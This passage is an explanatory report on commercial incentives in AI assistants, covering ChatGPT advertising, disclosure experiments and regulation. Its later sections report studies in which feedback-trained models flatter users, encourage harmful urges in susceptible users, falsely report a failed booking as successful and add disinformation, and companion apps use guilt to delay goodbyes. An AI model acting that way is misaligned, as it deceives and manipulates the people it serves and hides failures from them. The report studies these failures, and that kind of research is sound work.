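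A more detailed disclosure worked better in a political experiment. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI, and a third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

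| Disclosure | Change in support for the policy (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made no difference because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Even without the label, at least 98% said so afterwards. The researchers had also presented the chatbot to everyone as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. Reading its instructions still halved the effect, so it seems to matter whether people know how a chatbot has been instructed to influence them, and not only that it represents a campaign.

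For a bookshop, the equivalent would be to tell customers that it has instructed the chatbot to promote certain books. The warning in the book experiments came close to this but did not include the instructions. Showing customers the instructions might work better, although shoppers may have less reason to resist than voters do, because it is not surprising that a bookshop wants to sell a novel, and the novel may still be good.

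A separate program could also warn shoppers during the conversation. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, built one that alerted users to tactics such as flattery or favouring a brand. In an experiment with 150 people, participants followed 53.7% of the chatbot's slanted suggestions with the alerts, compared with 71.7% without them. Teaching people about the tactics beforehand had no significant effect, and neither did alerts that required a written reply.

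This is weaker evidence than the size of the reduction suggests, because only one of the four versions worked and each group had about 30 people. Some of the suggestions were also harmless, such as an ordinary travel tip after a compliment, so following them was not necessarily a mistake. The alerts did not make people better at reporting manipulation, so a warning may change what people do without making them much better at recognising the tactics.

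Companies have little reason to publish their chatbots' instructions voluntarily, because people who read the campaign's instructions found its methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a company could also misstate its purpose, so they argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from commercial goals, which would not depend on shoppers noticing or understanding a warning. Their neutral chatbot, which still put sponsored books first but had no instructions to promote them, gives some idea of the effect. It sold only slightly more sponsored books than chance would predict.

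## Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI places advertisements below ChatGPT's answers and promises that they do not affect what ChatGPT writes. This separation is close to what Salvi and colleagues recommend. Whether it holds matters far more in ChatGPT than in one online shop, because more than a billion people use ChatGPT every week.

### From an American test to 89 countries

On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced plans to put advertisements in ChatGPT in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), and it began a test in the United States on 9 February. It showed advertisements to logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month, but not to users on more expensive plans. Free users could turn advertisements off but then got fewer free messages a day, according to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

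ChatGPT's advertising business passed $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Advertising to More Markets After US Pilot*. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate. OpenAI reported a rate of $1 billion on 31 August in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* gave new totals for advertisers and countries.

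| Date in 2026 | Annualised advertising revenue | Advertisers | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | over $100 million | over 600 | 1 |
| 31 August | $1 billion | about 20,000 | over 40 |
| 21 October | – | over 100,000 | 89 |

The last two advertiser figures may not measure the same thing. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* describes the 100,000 as current users of the platform, up from 20,000 in late August. OpenAI says over 100,000 advertisers have run campaigns since the launch, which would include any that tried it once and left. The Information also gives 83 countries rather than 89, but *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* (Rijo, 2026) counted 63 in late September, and adding the 26 new countries gives 89.

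Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's revenue. Around the time of the August announcement, SiliconANGLE reported that the company's total annualised revenue was heading above $40 billion, so advertising made up about 2.5% of it. The Wall Street Journal put the total at about $50 billion at the end of November. Advertising revenue at the August rate would be 2% of that, though it has probably grown since.

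Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports that OpenAI is aiming for much more advertising revenue, with goals of $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, which is twice everything it now earns. It will probably miss the 2026 goal, unless the $2.5 billion is the annualised rate it hopes to reach in December. If advertising had earned $1 billion a year from the first day of the test, it would have brought in about $550 million by the end of August, and earning the other $1.95 billion by the end of December would take an annualised rate of nearly $6 billion. Wells Fargo's branches were under the most pressure when their goals were rising faster than customers' demand, and planning for $100 billion gives OpenAI a stronger incentive to sell than its present revenue implies.

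OpenAI has also made it easier to buy advertisements. In May it opened a tool that lets small businesses set up their own campaigns. In September Amazon began selling space in ChatGPT to some American advertisers (Hale, 2026, *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal*). Amazon was an unlikely partner because it had barred OpenAI's assistant from reading its product catalogue while it built its own shopping assistant (Brinsa, 2026, *Amazon Owns the Buyer, OpenAI Owns the Moment*). Two more advertising companies have since agreed to help fill unused space (The Information, *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*). In both arrangements OpenAI's system still controls which advertisement appears.

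### How the system chooses an advertisement

OpenAI's engineers described the advertising system in October 2026, an account covered by Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. Software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning.
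2. It compares these with an index of advertisements and retrieves the closest matches.
3. A language model trained for the purpose interprets the conversation and nominates candidates.
4. Further checks assess whether each candidate is eligible, relevant and likely to engage the user. Filters apply OpenAI's rules and the advertisers' targeting, keep campaigns within budget and remove duplicates.
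5. An auction decides which advertisement appears and what the advertiser pays.
6. A last check blocks anything that seems inappropriate or arrives too late. Another model writes a neutral introduction, and the advertisement appears below the answer.

The answer comes from different services, models and code than the advertisements do. If the advertising system is slow or fails, the user gets the answer without an advertisement.

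*What Is LLM Ad Infrastructure?* (2026), a guide from the advertising-software company Lapis, quotes OpenAI as calling the fifth step "a relevance-weighted, second-price auction". Suppose someone asks about a holiday in Peru. A hotel chain bids $4 for a click and a trekking company bids $3. The system rates the hotel's relevance at 0.5 and the trek's at 0.9. Multiplying each bid by its relevance gives scores of 2.0 and 2.7, so the trekking company wins with the lower bid. In the usual form of such an auction, it pays the smallest amount that would still have won, 2.0 ÷ 0.9, or about $2.22.

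Weighting ads by relevance keeps a rich advertiser from buying its way into every conversation. It also benefits OpenAI, which earns nothing from a pay-per-click ad that nobody clicks. But the user's and the company's interests only partly overlap, because the ad a person is most likely to click isn't always for the product that suits them best. For example, someone short of money may be very likely to click on an ad for an expensive loan.

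The incentive has become stronger since the test began. In February OpenAI said that if several advertisers matched a conversation, it would show the most relevant one first. Its help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, now describes a system that chooses ads by "expected relevance and outcomes". By the end of August, most campaigns were bidding for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases, and advertisers could install tools that report those outcomes to OpenAI.

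A purchase therefore counts as success for the advertising system, which creates a sales incentive like that of a banker's scorecard. But the incentive applies to the software that picks the advertisement. The model that writes the answer, unlike the flight-booking models, has no list of sponsors to favour. A bank would have a similar arrangement if its advisers had no sales targets but a colleague who had heard each conversation chose which leaflet to put on the counter.

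This design rules out the simplest way to make an assistant sell, as long as OpenAI keeps to it. OpenAI could still train the answering model in ways that happen to increase advertising revenue, or change what surrounds the answer. It has already made some changes of the second kind. In January, OpenAI planned to test advertisements at the bottom of answers. In October, its *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced larger visual advertisements and pictured them on screen while ChatGPT was generating an image.

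### Which promises an outsider can check

OpenAI published five principles with its January announcement, and they differ a good deal in how easily anyone outside the company can test them.

| Principle | What OpenAI promises | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Mission alignment | Advertising will support wider access to AI | Prices and limits on the free plan, but not the company's motives |
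| Answer independence | Advertisements do not influence answers, and are separate and labelled | The labels and their position; influence on answers only indirectly |
| Conversation privacy | Advertisers cannot see conversations, and OpenAI never sells them users' data | What advertisers receive, if they are willing to show it |
| Choice and control | Users can turn off personalisation, clear their advertising data and always have a way to avoid advertisements | Most of it, by trying the settings |
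| Long-term value | OpenAI does not optimise for time spent, and puts users' trust ahead of revenue | Almost nothing without internal records |

The promise of choice and control is the easiest to verify, but it is narrower than some users may assume. OpenAI has committed to offering one ad-free paid plan. As *ChatGPT Shows Ads* noted when the test was announced, that leaves OpenAI free to put ads on other paid plans, and Go subscribers already see them.

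Answer independence is the most important promise here. To test it, a researcher could ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions many times before and after a company starts advertising, and compare the results with those for similar companies that never advertise. If only the advertiser's products appeared more often afterward, that would be evidence against OpenAI's claim, but not proof, because companies often advertise when they have a new product or are getting more publicity, and either could change the answers. The test would also miss any change that favoured advertisers as a group, such as steering more conversations toward things to buy.

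OpenAI's promise not to optimize for time spent is hard to check. Advertising revenue depends on how many conversations people have as well as how long they last, so OpenAI could keep the promise and still reward a model for bringing people back every day. A model that learns from users' ratings may do this partly through flattery.

OpenAI tracks how users react to advertisements. In March it reported that they had no effect on its measures of trust and that users rarely dismissed them, and in August it said its measures were still strong. It gave no figures either time. Steady trust would also be weak evidence that answers are independent of advertising. Most people in the book experiment did not notice the chatbot's bias, and people who don't notice a bias have no reason to report less trust.

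An advertiser can learn something private about a user from a click, even without seeing the conversation. If a law firm's advertisement appears only when people ask about being injured at work, the firm can guess why a visitor has come. OpenAI says it has safeguards against very narrow targeting, but by August it was offering "custom audiences", a term that on other platforms usually means a list of specific people the advertiser wants to reach, such as past customers.

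### Irrelevant advertisements and sensitive conversations

Most independent evidence about how ChatGPT's ad system performs comes from the advertising trade, which cares mainly about whether the ads are worth the money. In August, MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reported that ads got clicks at a reasonable rate, but "the problem came after the click". Later that month, advertising agencies complained on LinkedIn that they weren't seeing results, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026).

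OpenAI's best examples do not establish that the advertisements are profitable for advertisers. One online shop took in three times what it spent on advertisements over 28 days. If the shop keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods, it earned 90 cents for every dollar of advertising and lost money. Some of those customers might also have bought from the shop without the advertisements.

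A badly matched advertisement annoys users but does them little harm. It also suggests that in August the system was not yet very good at working out what people could be persuaded to buy. However, advertisers who pay per purchase will want better matching, and the obvious way to provide it is to use more of what people tell ChatGPT. AdExchanger reported in June that OpenAI's David Dugan said about 20% of questions show a direct intention to buy something. Dugan also saw potential in other questions, such as a parent asking about the best season for a family trip to the Alps. The parent is not shopping yet, but the question "could be predictive of possibilities".

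OpenAI has loosened its advertising rules on sensitive subjects as the business has grown. During the American test, it kept advertisements away from "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August the company was allowing some advertisements for health and financial services, and had changed its rules four times since March.

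OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, allow approved American advertisers to promote products and services including credit cards, mortgages, personal loans, health insurance and dental care. Advertisements for debt settlement, credit repair, gambling and alcohol remain banned, as do political advertisements. OpenAI also bars all advertisements from conversations that reveal grief, loneliness, a serious health condition, serious financial hardship or an unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT.

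These rules would have kept advertisements out of the payday-loan conversations that Wu and colleagues tested. An approved lender can now advertise in ChatGPT, but not to someone who has just described serious financial hardship. Its advertisements may still appear when someone asks a general question about borrowing, since a passing mention of a sensitive subject does not necessarily block them.

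Keeping advertisements out of sensitive conversations depends largely on how well software can recognise distress. In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asks how a language model could reliably pick out sensitive topics among billions of personal questions. The concern is fair at that scale. If people had a billion conversations a week and 2% were sensitive, a filter that caught 99% of those would still miss 200,000. OpenAI accepts that its review will make mistakes and says it can pause an advertisement while it investigates. People who are upset may not notice that an advertisement shouldn't be there, so users' complaints will probably reveal only some of the errors.

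### Talking to the advertiser's agent

In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents. A user who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with an AI agent sponsored by the advertiser. OpenAI had hinted at this in January, when it described people asking an advertiser questions before deciding whether to buy.

Answer independence covers ChatGPT's own answers, but not those of a Sponsored Agent, which works for its sponsor. A user may therefore move from an assistant with no sponsor to favour to one meant to sell, in the same app and in much the same kind of conversation. In April, The Next Web (2026) warned about an earlier plan for conversational advertisements, saying that a format that "mimics the interface" people came to use could blur the line between advertising and ordinary answers. OpenAI's policies already forbid advertisements that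 imitate ChatGPT closely enough to mislead people, so Sponsored Agents will presumably have to look different.

In the book experiment, the instruction to sell made the chatbot persuasive. Sponsored Agents may have less effect than that chatbot, because people reach them by clicking on an advertisement and should know that the agent represents the advertiser. But a label and a warning did little to protect the book shoppers, so knowing this may not be enough to protect people who use Sponsored Agents.

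A sponsored agent could also be useful. A hotel's agent can provide details that a general assistant might get wrong, such as whether a room has a bath. People already put up with biased sales staff because the staff know the product, and users of a sponsored agent can go back to ChatGPT and ask whether another hotel is cheaper. The greatest risk is for people who mistake the agent's comparison with rivals for neutral advice.

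The telemarketing chatbot left people to close the sale, but a Sponsored Agent could also do that itself. If the format works, it will weaken one of the main reasons for moving staff into sales after their routine tasks are automated.

### Whether revenue will erode the principles

Few critics argue that ChatGPT's answers are already for sale. They worry more that the principles will give way as the money grows.

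Sergey Brin and Larry Page made an early version of this argument in 1998, the year they founded Google. In an appendix to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, they predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". When they searched for "cellular phone" on their prototype, one of the top results was a study of how phones distract drivers. They thought a search engine that sold advertisements to phone companies would have trouble justifying that result to those companies. They were most concerned about bias too small to notice, such as a slightly higher ranking for friendly companies.

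Google began selling advertisements two years later, and their appearance has clearly changed since then. Google once put a coloured background behind them, then used a small yellow label, then a green one, and by 2020 plain black text. In 2013 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection regulator, wrote to search companies that the features separating advertisements from ordinary results had become less noticeable. Google went some way against this trend in 2022, when it switched to the clearer word "Sponsored". The history shows that a company can weaken a label through many small changes. It is weaker evidence that advertisers bought better places in the ordinary results, which is what Brin and Page feared most.

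Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked at OpenAI for two years, resigned as the American test began and explained why in a New York Times essay. Hitzig warned that OpenAI was building a business with strong incentives to override its own rules, though Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow the principles and did not consider advertising wrong in itself. Hitzig compared the company to Facebook, which had promised early users control over their data and a vote on its policies, and later abandoned or weakened those promises. Many people have also told ChatGPT more intimate things, about their health, relationships and beliefs, because they thought it had nothing to sell them.

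Hitzig suggested ways to fund free access or limit the harm from advertising. Businesses that use AI for work their employees once did could pay a surcharge that subsidises access for everyone else. If OpenAI did sell advertising, an independent body could have binding power over how it used people's data. Or users' data could belong to a trust with a legal duty to act in their interests.

OpenAI responds that advertising lets people use better AI without paying for it. Computing is expensive, and a subscription that seems cheap in the United States is a lot of money in much of the world. Dugan told AdExchanger that there was "a direct tie between ads and the mission of our business". This is a serious argument, and critics of Britain's ban on commission for financial advisers made a similar one about people with small savings.

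The reply explains why OpenAI sells advertisements, but Hitzig asked who would stop the company from breaking its rules about them. OpenAI could keep the advertising, and the free access it pays for, and still let an outside auditor examine how it trains the model that writes ChatGPT's answers.

The record so far is mixed. I know of no evidence that advertising has changed ChatGPT's answers, and the labels and separate placement remain.

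Of its promises about advertising, OpenAI has changed only those on which subjects ads can appear near and where ads appear on the screen. It had described the limits on subjects as a rule for the test, so loosening them broke no commitment, but it did so within six months, while advertising was still a few per cent of revenue.

### Other ways to pay for an assistant

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, took the opposite position in February 2026. *Claude is a space to think* promised that Claude would carry no advertisements and that advertisers would not influence its answers. In Anthropic's example, a user mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising would look into the causes, while one that depended on advertising might also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argued that even separate, labelled advertisements would push a company toward maximising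 how often people use its product. It also ran Super Bowl commercials mocking advertising in AI.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's commercials dishonest because they showed advertisements interrupting answers in a way OpenAI had promised to avoid. He also accused Anthropic of selling an expensive product to rich people. Both companies had an interest in the argument. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and subscribers, so it gave up less by refusing advertisements than OpenAI would have. Anthropic's promise is also voluntary, and the company said it would explain why if it ever changed the policy.

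A company that sells subscriptions also has an incentive to upsell, because it gains when free users run into limits and when subscribers move to a more expensive plan. Customers can at least see this kind of selling and know who benefits.

OpenAI sells both subscriptions and advertisements, and the balance between them depends on how much each earns per user. Spread over a billion weekly users, $1 billion a year in advertising revenue is about $1 each. The figure is higher for people who see advertisements, since in August they appeared in only some countries and on two plans, but it is probably still far below the $96 a year that a Go subscriber pays. At these rates, OpenAI earns much more by persuading a free user to subscribe than by showing that user more advertisements.

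Facebook earned about $68 per user in the United States and Canada in the last three months of 2023, nearly three times what Go costs for the same period. If ChatGPT's advertising ever earned that much per user, OpenAI would have less reason to move people to ad-free plans and more reason to charge more for them.

Other large companies fall between OpenAI and Anthropic:

- Google said in January that it had no current plans for advertisements in its Gemini app, as Fortune (2026) reported. It already sold them in the AI-written parts of its search engine, and it lets brands show special offers in the shopping comparisons there, according to Seer Interactive's *What Marketers Should Know About AI in the Ecommerce & Advertising Landscape* (2026).
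- Microsoft began showing advertisements in its chatbot in 2023, and the same guide reports that people can now pay for goods inside Copilot, its assistant.
- Amazon began putting advertisements in its shopping assistant in 2024. It also earns money when people buy from its shop, so it has a sales incentive even when nobody has sponsored the product.
- Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to choose advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in December 2025, except in some regions. It also offers businesses an agent that deals with their customers, according to IPA's *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar*.

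An assistant can therefore help sell things without showing an advertisement in the conversation. Under Meta's arrangement, for example, the chat supplies the information and the selling happens later in another app.

Advertising could also enter an assistant's answers through the articles it reads. According to IPA, a trade body for advertising agencies, TIME magazine makes versions of its articles for AI systems and lets brands pay to include information in them. An assistant that used such an article could repeat a sponsor's claims without the sponsorship label, even if the assistant's operator earned nothing and didn't know about the payment. Perplexity, an AI search company, has reportedly blocked this material. OpenAI keeps its advertising system separate from the model that answers questions, but that would not stop the model from using these articles.

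### The law on chatbot advertising

Advertisements in ChatGPT are subject to general American advertising law, which has no special rules for them. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices, and the Commission's 2015 policy on advertising formats treats an advertisement as deceptive if its appearance misleads people about whether it is an advertisement. Labeling an advertisement and placing it below the answer with a clear gap does much to meet that standard, while an undisclosed paid recommendation inside the answer would be much harder to defend.

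The same law makes OpenAI's principles partly enforceable, because a company that breaks a public promise to its customers may be deceiving them. The regulator used this reasoning against Facebook, which in 2011 settled charges that it had misled users about their privacy. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion for violating the resulting order. But a regulator has to discover the broken promise first, and Facebook's fine came eight years after its settlement. A company can also usually change a promise for the future if it tells people, as OpenAI did with its rules on health and finance.

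OpenAI's rules bar advertisements on accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18. *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that the company relies on account information and, where available, age predictions, so a teenager mistaken for an adult could still see advertisements.

OpenAI brought advertising to 31 European countries in August, according to *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). European rules are more detailed. European Union consumer law already bans companies from hiding the commercial purpose of what they show people and from presenting paid search results without clearly disclosing the payment.

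The Digital Services Act has applied to online platforms since February 2024. It requires them to label each advertisement, name the advertiser and explain the main reasons a person is seeing it. Platforms may not target people using profiles based on sensitive data such as health or religion, and they may not use any profiles to target users they know to be children. The Act defines a platform as a service that stores its users' content and shares it with the public, a definition that fits a private conversation with ChatGPT poorly.

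ChatGPT's web search fits the Act's definition of a search engine more easily. Once the European Commission has formally designated them, the largest search engines must keep a public archive of their advertisements, showing who paid for each one and whom it targeted. This archive would help outsiders run the test of answer independence by showing exactly when each company started advertising.

The EU's AI Act goes beyond labels. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Under its preamble, ordinary, lawful advertising does not in itself count as manipulation. A chatbot might break this rule if it talked someone in financial trouble into a ruinous loan. Praising a sponsored novel and finding fault with the others would almost certainly be allowed under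 the rule, because the harm is too small.

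## Training assistants on user approval

A company can give sponsors no influence over its model and still train the model to please users. Developers collect user ratings and reward the model for highly rated answers. In experiments, models trained this way have learned several habits of a bad salesperson, including flattering people, hiding bad news and working out who is easiest to influence. None of these experiments shows a model pushing products that nobody had asked or rewarded it to sell.

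### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users or flattered them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

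OpenAI published two explanations within a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The second described what had changed in training. OpenAI improves a model partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

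Each change had looked helpful when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed, so the ratings are a likely cause but perhaps not the only one.

OpenAI's standard tests of the update looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though others were more worried about its tone and style. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the experts' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call".

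The user test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it partly measured what the new training rewarded. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so a model that had learned to win ratings by flattery would do well on it.

### How ratings reward flattery

Suppose many people show an assistant a business plan with a serious flaw. One possible answer points out the flaw, and another praises the plan. Of the people who get the candid answer, 70% give it a thumbs-up. Of those who get praise, 80% do. The developer's main reward signal, which also takes account of accuracy, gives the candid answer 0.8 and the praise 0.6. If w is the weight on users' ratings, the total reward is:

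R = (1 − w) × main signal + w × share of thumbs-up

When the two signals count equally, the candid answer scores 0.75 and the praise 0.70, so training favours candour. Once w, the ratings' share of the total, passes two-thirds, training favours praise. At three-quarters, for example, the praise scores 0.75 and the candid answer 0.725. A series of small changes can therefore have little visible effect until one of them pushes w past that point, which fits OpenAI's description of changes that seemed harmless separately.

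Raters may sincerely want good advice, but they rate the answer before they have tried the plan, and someone who has heard only praise for a plan does not know about its flaw. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting such quirks in their human judges to make answers look better without improving them. The developer has the same problem as a bank that can count its bankers' sales but cannot measure the quality of their advice.

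### Finding the users who can be influenced

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had demonstrated a more extreme version of this months before the GPT-4o update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round of training, they collected new conversations with the updated model and trained it again, until the ratings stopped improving.

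The simulated users, played by other language models, came to the assistant for four kinds of help:

- In therapy-style conversations, people wanted support for harmful urges such as taking drugs. The model learned to encourage them.
- People asked for advice about trying something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views.
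- People asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. They could not see the error, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

These habits appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of these situations. The false booking most resembles the misconduct at Wells Fargo, since both protected a rating by hiding a problem. Some Wells Fargo employees entered false phone numbers to keep the bank from surveying unhappy customers.

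At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy conversations with a population in which only 2% did. The background descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. It did this even when the descriptions did not call the users gullible, so it could use other clues.

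Ordinary tests can easily miss this. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would include only about 20 with them. Even if the model gave harmful advice in all 20, it would behave well 98% of the time. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity on the model trained with 2% susceptible users, and it scored no worse than before training.

Their attempts to fix the problem worked only partly. Adding safety examples, which made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the booking assistant from lying, but it then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

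Williams and colleagues did not train on feedback from real people, partly because it would have been unethical to expose them to harmful advice. The experiment therefore shows what this kind of training can produce if some people reward harmful answers, but not how often that happens. Companies also combine user ratings with other signals and have additional safeguards. However, the researchers found the same pattern in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

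A model trained on users' ratings can learn to tailor its answers to please each user, because a user's messages reveal a good deal about that user. Training on paid raters' judgements mostly avoids this risk. The model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what pleases raters in general.

### Training for votes and attention

Rewards from an audience can have similar effects. In El and Zou's sales experiment, models trained to win customers misrepresented products slightly more often. They repeated the experiment with campaign messages for real political candidates and social media posts about real news stories, using simulated voters and readers in place of customers. The table covers the variant that also trained the models on the audience's comments.

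| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Elections:** contests won | 50% | 53.0% | 50% | 54.9% |
| Messages with disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Messages with populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| **Social media:** contests won | 50% | 57.5% | 50% | 52.4% |
| Posts with disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
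| Posts encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled as the model became better at winning readers, which was the largest change. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the news article gave it as at least 78. Llama's posts also won more readers but contained less disinformation than before, so competing for attention does not always make a model less truthful.

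The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was by pairing a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation. The gain came from Llama and the rise from Qwen, which the researchers had trained by a different method. The table avoids this problem by using one training method and listing each model's gains and harms together.

People judged only the sales pitches, and another language model labeled which messages contained disinformation or harmful encouragement. El and Zou also gave the models something to promote. Their results therefore show how a reward for winning over an audience can distort a persuasive message, but not whether a general assistant would start persuading people unprompted.

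### What flattery does to users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers then tested whether people discount sycophancy, which would matter less if they did.

They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. This is weaker evidence of flattery than it seems, because the models had to give a verdict without explaining it, and random guessing would have sided with the poster about half the time. Including posts whose writers were judged to be in the right would have helped to distinguish flattery from poor judgement.

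The experiments with people provide better evidence. In these three experiments, 2,405 Americans received a reply that either endorsed their side of a personal conflict or said they were in the wrong. In two, participants read about a conflict adapted from the Reddit forum and imagined themselves in it. In the third, 800 people each sent a chatbot eight messages discussing a real conflict from their own lives.

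In the live conversations, people who got the agreeable chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who got the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for the Reddit conflicts, where ratings of being in the right were 43% to 62% higher and willingness to repair was 21% to 28% lower. Telling people that a reply came from an AI did not reduce its influence on their judgement.

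People nevertheless rated the agreeable replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the live experiment they said they were 13% more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions. Training on those ratings would make the model more agreeable, and a developer who judged the change by whether users intended to return would think it had worked.

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version of the chatbot, so they used one that disapproved of the user as the comparison. Some of the difference may therefore come from people resenting criticism. The researchers also measured what people intended to do, and someone who intends to return to a chatbot may not.

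Other evidence suggests the harm has limits. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that chatbots made more sycophantic than usual did not polarise people's choices. Both results can be true, since people may become more convinced they are right in a quarrel without making more extreme decisions elsewhere.

### Companion apps that delay a goodbye

Some chatbots also try to keep people talking, much as a salesperson might delay a customer at the door. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied six apps that offer friendship, romance or emotional support. They used GPT-4o to write a user's side of short conversations, ended each with a goodbye, and recorded 200 replies from each app. Two researchers then checked the replies for attempts to make the user stay through guilt, curiosity or pressure.

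| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Carried advertisements | Sold subscriptions or extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31.0% | No | Yes |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

Across the five apps that sold something, 37.4% of replies were manipulative. Some suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and others claimed that the chatbot would suffer alone. In a few, the chatbot pretended to physically restrain the user.

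To test whether such replies keep people talking, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who got an ordinary farewell stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. Those who were told that the chatbot wanted "to say one more thing" before they left stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Guilt and pressure had smaller effects, but every tactic kept people longer than the ordinary farewell did.

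People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. Curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and some of the other replies made people angry enough to answer back. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite. A company that measured only engagement, meaning how much and how often people use its app, would count all of this as success.

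The tactics could still be bad for business. In a further experiment, they made people more likely to say they would stop using the app or criticise it to others. Needy and coercive replies had the largest effect.

Nobody outside the companies knows how the apps came to respond this way. A company could have trained its model on engagement or put the tactic in the system prompt. On Character.ai, users create many of the characters, so a possessive reply may come from a character that a user wrote that way. The audit shows that the behaviour is common in some apps, but not that their companies intended it.

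### Sycophancy in 2026 models

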